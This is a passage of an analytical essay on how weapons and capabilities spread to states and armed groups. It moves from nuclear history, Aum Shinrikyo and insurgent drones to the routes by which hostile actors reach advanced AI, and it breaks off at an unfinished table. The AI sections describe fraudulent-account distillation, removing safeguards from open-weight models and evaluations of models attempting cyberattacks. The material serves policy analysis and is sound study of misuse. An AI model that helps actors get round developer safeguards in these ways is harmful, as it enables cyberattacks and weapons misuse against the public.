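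Design seemed to be a smaller obstacle. In May 1964, a few months before China's first test, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment. It hired three physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. The project ran until April 1967 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). According to the National Security Archive, it concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The physicists later learned that a bomb built to their design would have had about the explosive force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department official named Fulton told a colleague that the three had reached a workable design while working only part-time, and described the implications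 as fairly serious.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. In a passage that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, they contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents. Stolen blueprints contain only explicit knowledge. Drawing on the history of the weapon's spread and the recollections of designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to do some of the inventing again.

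According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Dennis also gives the example of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with full access to the secrets of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. But Dennis acknowledges that Livermore was trying to make a new kind of weapon, which is harder than copying an old one.

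These findings are compatible. The three physicists in California produced a design on paper and were not asked to build it, while most of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is needed to turn a design into a finished weapon. Programmes short of experienced people took longer and cost more, but they usually succeeded once they had the fissile material. Seven states have tested a bomb since the United States did, and six of them got a substantial explosion at the first attempt. The exception is North Korea, whose 2006 test was far weaker than planned. This record agrees with Dennis's own view that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it.

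The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink. Dennis gives the example of the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually gifted technician. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine. Any estimate of how much tacit knowledge protects against a weapon should therefore account for how much of it a buyer can now get with the equipment.

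### Why most capable states stayed out

By the mid-1990s, about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme, according to an estimate cited in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996). Only ten countries have ever built them. Debs and Monteiro count more than a dozen others that started nuclear programmes with a military side and then stopped. Technical difficulty may have discouraged some of them, but it cannot explain why West Germany, Japan and Sweden never built nuclear weapons.

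Most scholars and officials used to think it was obvious that states build the bomb when they face a serious threat they cannot meet in another way. Scott Sagan calls this the security model. In this model, the bomb spread in a chain reaction, with the American bomb leading to the Soviet one and the Soviet threat leading to the British and French bombs. China built its bomb after American threats of nuclear attack in the 1950s, India responded to China, and Pakistan responded to India. Sagan objects to how scholars support the model, though he doesn't deny that threats matter. He argues that they start from a decision to build, look back for a threat that must have caused it, and can nearly always find one. They also rely on leaders' accounts of their own motives, and leaders naturally claim to have acted in the national interest.

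Sagan offers two alternatives to the security model. In one, the domestic politics model, scientists, military services or politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests. India fits this model better than the security model. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, and American intelligence thought India could follow by 1967 or 1968. Instead, Indian officials and scientists argued for years about whether to build one. When Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test, the military had no part in the planning, and the defence minister learned of the decision ten days beforehand. She was in serious political trouble at the time, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that nobody knows her reasons, since she never explained them.

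In the norms model, a state builds or renounces the bomb because of what possession symbolises about the country. Sagan thinks that French leaders wanted one mainly as a mark of great-power status. France made both of the decisions that started its weapons programme before the Suez crisis of 1956, so they are not accounted for by the usual explanation, that France learned from Suez not to rely on the United States. Several of its neighbours had as much reason to fear the Soviet Union and did not build a bomb. By the 1990s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, acquiring nuclear weapons associated a country with Iraq and North Korea instead, and Ukraine gave up more than 4,000 weapons that it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

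Ukraine is weaker evidence than it looks. Moscow had kept the launch codes for the long-range missiles, so Ukraine never fully controlled them, and it received American money and security assurances for giving up the weapons. Sagan accepts that the money mattered, and argues that the treaty made it easier for other governments to offer aid and threaten sanctions together.

*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies to Sagan that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security shapes both. This is probably true in many cases, but it makes the security model hard to refute, because any domestic dispute about the bomb will involve someone's view of a threat.

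Debs and Monteiro have a better defence, because their version of the security model predicts when a threatened state will fail to get the bomb. They argue that a state needs both the opportunity and the willingness to build the bomb, which is separate from willingness to use it. A state is willing when the bomb would improve its security by more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity when its enemies cannot credibly threaten to attack the programme before it succeeds.

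The two conditions often conflict. A weak state has the most to gain from a bomb, but its enemies can attack it most easily and so are likely to stop it. A strong state is safer from attack but needs the weapon less. An ally's protection makes an attack on the programme riskier, but a fully reliable ally removes the reason for having a programme. This leaves two ways for a state facing a grave threat to get the bomb. Either it is strong compared with its enemies, as the Soviet Union was, or it has an ally that gives it some protection but not enough. By their count, no weak state without a powerful protector has ever succeeded.

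The theory also explains why American pressure stopped some allies and not others. The threat of losing American support worked on Taiwan, which could not have survived without that support, but similar threats failed with Israel, which could manage alone. Debs and Monteiro doubt that restricting the supply of nuclear technology does much by itself, because a government that believes its survival is at stake will make greater sacrifices to get the bomb.

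With only ten successes, the evidence for this theory depends heavily on how a few difficult cases are classified, above all North Korea, which is counted among states with a loose ally. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some governments keep working on nuclear technology without an obvious enemy. Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s, Maximiano da Fonseca, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His own navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment at the time, officially for submarines. This may be partly because a state can gain from an unfinished programme. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the ability to build a bomb can by itself discourage an enemy, which would give governments a reason to start a programme and then stop.

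### South Africa

South Africa is a good test of these theories because it built the bomb and then gave it up. Its last white president, F. W. de Klerk, explained the programme to parliament in March 1993 on security grounds, citing the Soviet threat in southern Africa, the Cuban troops who began arriving in Angola in 1975 and the country's isolation. South Africa built six bombs and kept them in pieces in a secret store. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the arsenal, and if necessary test a bomb, to frighten the United States into helping. By 1989 Angola had a ceasefire, Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending, so the reason for the bombs had gone.

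Sagan shows that the dates do not fit this story well. Research began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and the prime minister, John Vorster, approved the first explosive devices in 1974, before the Cubans came. Scientists from the programme have said that they originally intended the explosions for mining. Nobody consulted the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. The timing of the programme's end does not fit well either. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government burned the programme's records before it told anyone that the bombs had existed, which suggests to Sagan that it did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs.

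This account of the programme's beginning is strong for 1971 but weaker for 1974. In April 1974 a coup in Portugal brought down a government that had fought to keep Angola and Mozambique. South Africa was about to lose the friendly colonial governments on its borders, so Vorster had new reasons to worry well before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. The programme began as a scientists' project but may have become a military one as the region changed.

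*Apartheid and Aggression* argues that the bomb had a clear strategic purpose and was not the folly of unsophisticated politicians. It takes seriously the objection that South Africa was stronger than all its neighbours and that a bomb is no use against guerrillas. Debs and Monteiro argue that this superiority gave South Africa the opportunity to build, since no neighbour could have stopped it, but their theory also holds that a strong state will build only under a very serious threat. A direct Soviet attack would have been serious enough, but it was never likely, so the theory has to rest on how the government saw the danger. That makes the beliefs and interests of particular officials part of the explanation, as Sagan argues.

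The security model better explains why South Africa finished its bombs than why it began work on them. Domestic politics explains why it got rid of them so quickly and secretly, although its improved security surely made the decision easier. Norms seem to have mattered least, since South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991, after it had dismantled the bombs.

### Cost and organisation

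Michael Horowitz, whose objections to the nuclear analogy for AI came up earlier, set out a general theory of how weapons spread in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory predicts who will adopt a new way of fighting from what it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Cost includes the price of each weapon and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change includes new training, careers and ideas about how to fight, which older and more rigid forces find harder to accept. Rich established powers should adopt first and keep their advantage when the new way of fighting is expensive but requires little change, while newer organisations can overtake them when it is cheap but requires a lot of change.

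Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as expensive, with fairly modest demands on organisation. This is sensible, because in 1945 an ordinary bomber with a specially trained crew could deliver one. The theory fits the bomb's early spread, since the first four states to follow the United States were all large powers and three were already major industrial economies. It also explains why most governments never came close to building a bomb, and why some looked for an ally that had one instead.

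The theory does much less well after that. Japan, West Germany, Italy and Canada could all have afforded the bomb but didn't build it, while Pakistan and North Korea, both poor, did. The theory is mainly about capacity, so its failure to predict demand is not surprising, but anyone who had used wealth to guess which states would have the bomb by 2006 would have got most of the later ones wrong.

Organisation also mattered a great deal, though the difficulty lay in managing the project to build the weapon rather than in the area the theory emphasises. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose work Debs and Monteiro summarise, finds that states trying to build the bomb since 1970 have generally taken a very long time, and he blames bad management and the political institutions around it. Debs and Monteiro reply that poor management can delay a programme but does not explain why a government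 abandons one. The delay may still affect the result, since it gives enemies more time to attack and the government more time to change its mind. Neither Iraq nor Libya built a bomb, although both had oil money and many years to spend it.

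## How weapons reached terrorists and insurgents

Terrorists and insurgents have seldom been the first to use a new weapon, and most of the weapons they used most effectively were already on general sale. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin connects this with how inventions develop. The atomic bomb came from closed innovation, in which a government funds the work and restricts the knowledge to specialists with security clearances. Dynamite, radio and the aeroplane came from open innovation, in which private inventors and firms develop products that anyone can buy, and buyers find unplanned uses for them.

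Cronin's book *Power to the People* lists the features that armed groups look for in a weapon. According to Hammes's (2020) review of the book, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, the weapon should be easy to get, cheap, simple to use, portable, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if it has many uses, combines well with other technologies and has a symbolic effect. Another review, from Air University Press, adds that the technology should no longer be cutting-edge. By then, manufacturers have fixed most of the faults and plenty of people know how it works.

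Cronin drew her list from dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, which many groups adopted. Any popular weapon is likely to look accessible and effective in hindsight, so a fair test of the list must also include weapons that groups wanted but failed to get.

### Dynamite

Soon after Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, it became an ordinary product for mining and construction. Cronin cites an Oregon price of 36 cents a pound. The People's Will, the Russian revolutionary group behind the attack on the tsar's train, killed Alexander II in St Petersburg in 1881. Technically trained members of the group made explosives themselves in rented flats instead of simply buying them.

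The Fenians, Irish nationalists with supporters and money in the United States, bombed British cities between 1881 and 1885. They smuggled some of their dynamite, an American commercial brand, across the Atlantic. In January 1885 they damaged the Tower of London and the House of Commons. The campaign killed very few bystanders, and three bombers died at London Bridge when their own device exploded.

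Anarchists then began using dynamite on every inhabited continent. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and Hammes, reviewing Cronin's book, writes that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. A review in Small Wars Journal gives 200 miles for Europe. This suggests that bombers used explosives made and sold nearby. But the factories were also close to mines and industrial cities, where anarchists had most of their followers and strikes were most bitter, so some of the bombings would have been near factories even if the explosives had come from far away.

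European governments began to regulate explosives, and Hammes credits this with reducing the bombings. The United States did not, and anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934. Hammes says the bombings stopped only when the country dealt with the grievances behind them. European police forces had also begun to share intelligence, which Cronin considers essential to ending the wave, so regulation alone doesn't explain the decline in Europe.

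The Kalashnikov fits Cronin's scheme less well, because the Soviet state designed it for its own army. It reached insurgents because factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China made it in enormous numbers, and many of the rifles ended up on the black market. A weapon can apparently start in a closed programme and still spread like a commercial product if it is simple to use and states make far more than they can track.

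### Small drones

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was the first to use small commercial drones as weapons on a large scale. In October 2016 a drone with a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that by spring 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. An American general recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped.

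The group bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in seven or more countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers set up firms in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh that moved money and equipment for it. The group's workshops then modified the drones, which by one description was work a clever high-school student could do. Rassler thinks the planning took at least a year, so the campaign was less sudden than it looked. The campaign killed few people and faded as the group lost territory. Observers reported only seven sightings of its drones in September 2017.

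Other groups have since copied the idea. ACLED, an organisation that collects reports of political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks in the preceding five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The count includes gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents, so it is larger than the number of groups with political aims. The attacks are much more geographically concentrated than the groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 per cent of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.

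Elsewhere, drone attacks have increased recently and steeply. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. The ministry's 2025 count is about double ACLED's, but both counts rose several-fold between 2024 and 2025.

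The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, shows how such a weapon moves from one war to another. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to the Reuters article *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) reports fewer than ten strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, which would leave roughly a hundred of the 187 for 2026 so far.

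First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera, became common in Ukraine in 2023. JNIM first used them about two years later, in February 2025. The Tuareg separatists who fight alongside it first attacked Russian and Malian troops with exploding drones in July 2024. Their spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had given them a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the region. If the spokesman is right, the skill can be taught in a month, but the separatists took another ten months to use it in battle.

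Drones that cost a few hundred dollars now threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions. But jihadists in West Africa have remained well behind the leading armies. *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (La Región, 2026) describes an August report by UN monitors, who found that JNIM mostly dropped improvised munitions from modified commercial drones. None of the region's three main jihadist groups had used swarms, or drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Drones also account for only a small part of the killing. Of the 5,980 people who died in air and drone attacks in Africa over a year, about 80 per cent were killed by conventional bombing, which only governments could carry out.

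### Aum Shinrikyo

No terrorist group is known to have worked harder on chemical and biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with more money, talent and time than almost any other violent group. Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, founded it in the 1980s. In 1989 it gained legal status as a religion, which brought tax advantages and made the police reluctant to investigate it. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and said it had more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. It recruited graduates in chemistry, physics, medicine and engineering. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost. The sect began preparing for mass killing that year.

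The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo started with germ weapons. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in biology, led its work on botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 the sect sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin at targets that included government buildings and American naval bases, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In the summer of 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about a smell, but the material was harmless. After three years and several attacks, the programme had apparently killed nobody, and the authorities didn't learn of the attacks for a long time.

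The sect had more success with chemical weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, first made the nerve agent sarin in 1993. The sect built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce it by the ton, but the plant had repeated accidents and leaks and never worked as planned. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land case against the sect. Seven people died soon afterwards and several hundred were injured. An eighth victim died in 2008 after fourteen years of severe disability. After the attack, the police suspected her husband, who had raised the alarm.

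In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's compound, and Asahara's followers destroyed most of their stock. When they learned in March that the police were planning a raid, they hurriedly made a new batch, and on 20 March five of them released it on five trains of the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's late-1990s article *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Most of the injured had slight symptoms or none, and about a thousand showed clear signs of poisoning. The police raided the sect two days after the attack. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018.

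*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the fullest explanation of why the sect fell short. The researchers interviewed leading members extensively, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, stressed practical skill when he presented the findings. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Tsuchiya's ordinary training carried over to the new task much better than Endo's did.

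The sect's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Because Asahara had complete authority, projects could get money and buildings at once, but he chose their leaders for their devotion, and few people dared to tell him when a weapon didn't work. The sect relied on its own members and kept them apart from one another, so Endo could hardly ask an experienced outsider for help. Danzig and colleagues also found that spreading an agent effectively was a separate problem from making it, and the sect never fully solved that problem for either kind of weapon.

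This explanation depends heavily on the memories of prisoners, who had reasons to play down their part. It is still persuasive about the germ programme, which failed even though the police left the sect alone for years. It is less reassuring about sarin, because Danzig and colleagues conclude that the chemical programme was more capable than the underground attack suggested. The sect had destroyed its better stock ten weeks earlier. Even so, one dynamite bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed at least 30 people, more than the two sarin attacks together.

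### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda began looking for nuclear material in the early 1990s. A defector, Jamal al-Fadl, told an American court that he had helped arrange a $1.5 million purchase of uranium in Sudan. He didn't know whether the sale went through, and the material was probably fake or useless. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had left Pakistan's nuclear programme two years earlier. Bin Laden claimed, almost certainly falsely, to have fissile material, and Mahmood drew him a sketch of a bomb. Mahmood's expertise was in producing nuclear material, not designing weapons. In November bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he already had nuclear and chemical weapons as a deterrent.

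Al-Qaeda's germ programme was more serious. In a 1999 memorandum, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist, to look for equipment and cultures. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in laboratory science, then spent several months in 2001 trying to set up anthrax production near Kandahar. The American invasion that autumn ended the work. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies believed before the war, but nobody has shown that al-Qaeda had a usable germ weapon.

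While Sufaat was still working, someone in the United States posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Phrases in the letters suggested an Islamist author, and many officials suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence pointed to a flask in Ivins's charge but could not by itself prove the origin of the anthrax. The case against him also rests on his working hours and behaviour.

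If the FBI is right, Ivins did not have to acquire what Aum and al-Qaeda had spent years trying to get. A state programme had given him the material and a laboratory, and he had decades of practice. He would also be an exception to the pattern Amodei describes, in which people with the skill to spread disease have too much to lose. Governments had built laboratories like his to defend against biological weapons, and after the letters the United States greatly increased the number of people working in them.

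### Why no group has had a nuclear weapon

A group could in principle build a nuclear weapon, steal one, buy one or be given one. Making fissile material takes an industry, so a group that wanted to build a bomb would first have to steal or buy the material. One of Aum's leaders wrote down a question about the price of a nuclear warhead during his dealings in Russia, and the sect bought a remote sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium. Neither effort succeeded. Police in several countries have seized stolen fissile material since the 1990s, but the amounts in the published cases are far too small for a bomb. States guard finished weapons more closely than material, and many weapons have coded locks. A government that gave a weapon away would lose control of it and might face retaliation if investigators traced the weapon back to that government.

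People disagree about how reassuring this is. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that on the current path a nuclear attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. He argued that getting the material was the only really hard step, that Russia and other countries guarded theirs badly, and that a group with enough of it could build a crude bomb. He therefore concluded that governments could prevent nuclear terrorism almost entirely by securing the material.

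John Mueller, another political scientist, replied in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the plotters would have to complete about twenty steps, from finding corrupt insiders to setting the bomb off at the target, and that failure at any of them would end the plot. If each step has a one-in-two chance of success, the whole plot succeeds about once in a million attempts, and if each has a one-in-three chance, about once in 3.5 billion.

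Mueller's arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the odds he guesses for each step. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the plot would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. The steps are also not independent, because a group good enough to get through the first ten is probably better than average at the rest. Mueller explains convincingly why plots with many steps tend to fail, but his odds are only illustrations.

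Michael Levi took a more moderate view in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He accepted that the danger was real but pointed out that no single defence has to be perfect. A plot that gets past the guards at a storage site may still fail because of an informer, a faulty design or a border search, and a group that expects such failures may choose a simpler attack. Allison treats the theft as nearly the whole problem, while Mueller and Levi treat it as one of several. The Nth Country Experiment partly supports Allison, since three inexperienced physicists produced a workable design on paper. Aum's record supports his critics, because a rich group with trained scientists made serious mistakes with weapons much easier to build than a nuclear bomb.

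*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) criticises Allison and others for predicting a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, when none had occurred in the roughly 25 years after Aum's attacks. The criticism is fair, but while the absence of attacks is strong evidence against a very high risk, it hardly helps to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. If the risk of a nuclear attack had been a constant 50 per cent per decade since 2004, there would still be about one chance in five of reaching 2026 without one. At 10 per cent per decade, the chance would be nearly four in five. Allison also made his forecast conditional on governments carrying on as they were, and they have since removed or better protected a good deal of material.

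### Materials, skill and secrecy together

The Islamic State allows an unusually direct comparison between drones and chemical weapons, because it worked on both in the same years and with the same resources. It ruled more people than live in New York City, taxed them, and attracted some 40,000 foreign recruits. About half a year after its first killing by drone, it was carrying out dozens of drone attacks a month. It also used chlorine many times and from 2015 made mustard gas, but only at low concentrations, and neither chemical changed the course of a battle. American forces killed one of its chemical specialists in 2015 and captured another in 2016. Losing a drone pilot mattered much less than losing a chemical specialist, since another recruit could soon learn the pilot's job.

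The comparison supports a more specific claim than Cronin's list does: armed groups readily adopt weapons they can buy and use without specialists, but tend to fail when a weapon requires scarce materials, tacit knowledge and secrecy together. Each of these requirements makes the others harder to meet. A group in hiding cannot advertise for a teacher or ask outsiders why an experiment went wrong. Its orders for unusual materials attract attention, and moving to avoid the police interrupts its work. A government can hire experts openly, buy what it needs and fence off the site.

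One of these obstacles alone is often not enough to stop a group. The People's Will worked in secret and needed a few skilled members, but its materials were ordinary. Aum had the money for materials, and the police barely interfered with it for several years. Its chemists succeeded, but its biologists did not. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle in the germ programme, while police pressure and an unreliable factory did more to limit the sarin.

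A state sponsor can remove all three obstacles at once. Afghan guerrillas shot down three Soviet helicopters with four American Stinger missiles in 1986, and Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a cruise missile in 2006. Neither group could have developed such weapons, but their sponsors supplied both the missiles and the training to use them. Governments have supplied missiles and rifles to groups like these, but no government is known to have given one a nuclear weapon.

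## How advanced AI reaches hostile states and armed groups

A government that supplies missiles to an insurgency no longer has those missiles, but copying software leaves the original in place, and the copy works just as well. A hostile state or armed group that wants an advanced AI model can train one, use a hosted model under a false identity, download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed model, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. These routes differ in what they cost, how long they take and who can block them.

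### A leaked weapon made of code

The best precedent is EternalBlue, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used it for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Others therefore waited longer for EternalBlue than the Soviet Union did for the atomic bomb, but they all gained access on the same day.

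On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. Criminals also used EternalBlue, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but no terrorist group used it in an attack of comparable size. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploits on 14 March, a month before the leak, so the worst damage fell on organisations that had left computers unpatched. NotPetya could also reach patched machines by using passwords it found on infected ones.

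When Microsoft patches a flaw, the exploit for it can become nearly worthless, but a leaked AI model that is good at finding software flaws can still look for new ones. Defenders can use the same model to find those flaws first, but they then have to get the patches installed, as in 2017.

### Training a model

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, the electricity to run them and researchers who can keep a long training run from going wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used about one eleventh as many to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, with 150 for GPT-5 and 148 for Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels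 its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that developers who follow the leader can match its earlier performance with much less computation.

Money alone is not enough to build a frontier model. In May 2023 a government-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates published Falcon-40B, which scores about 104 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, released two months earlier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek rivaled American models about a year and a half after its founding in 2023, but it started with chips and engineers from its founder's hedge fund. A state that had neither would probably need several years to catch up.

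Governments can obstruct this route by restricting the sale of chips, though some chips still get through. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia. The attempt significantly delayed the model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 is about three to six months behind the most advanced models.

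An armed group can hardly train advanced AI itself. Even the Islamic State at its height could not have kept a large datacentre supplied and running under air attack. Armed groups face a similar barrier to producing fissile material.

AI stops resembling nuclear weapons after training. Each atomic bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, so a state with a proven design still has to keep its plants running to build more. Once a developer has trained a model, each further copy costs almost nothing. Running a copy takes hardware and electricity, but very little compared with training.

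### Using a hosted model under a false identity

The user of a hosted model needs only an internet connection, a means of payment and an identity that the developer will accept. Access can take minutes, and a customer using a false identity gets the latest public models as soon as legitimate customers do. Armed groups, including Boko Haram in Nigeria, have also used hosted models.

A developer can use its safeguards to stop hostile users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The report can include only users the company caught, so it shows that hostile actors try to misuse its models and sometimes fail, but not how often they succeed.

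Blocking a whole country from using an AI model is difficult. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. But Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to three Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

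Developers can also hold back their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI reserves its models' strongest cyber capabilities for vetted users. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the US government restricted access to the latest versions of Mythos through an export-control directive, which it has since lifted. A false identity that works for an ordinary account may not survive this vetting. Hostile actors who use hosted models therefore get recent models with the most dangerous abilities blocked or missing.

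### Downloading an open-weight model

An open-weight model comes without those restrictions, and anyone can download it within hours of its release, but it is usually less capable. The largest ones need powerful hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Any government could afford suitable machines, and many armed groups could buy or rent them.

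Only the developer is well placed to stop this route, and only before it releases the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The delay may give a few software companies time to make urgent repairs, but once the weights are published, anyone who has them can work on removing the safeguards.

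The safeguards in earlier models of this kind were weak. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting them (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, a security consultant saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could use the model for their own purposes. These discussions show that the people most likely to misuse such a model hear about it quickly, but they are poor evidence of successful attacks.

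### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score on the index and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. Each day's lag was the time since that date.

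The result depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they instead required its central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

They also measured the gap in points, and it averaged eight. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so six months seems more accurate than four.

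In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at four to seven months for cyberattacks, the only use AISI measured. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

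| Comparison | Lag | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|
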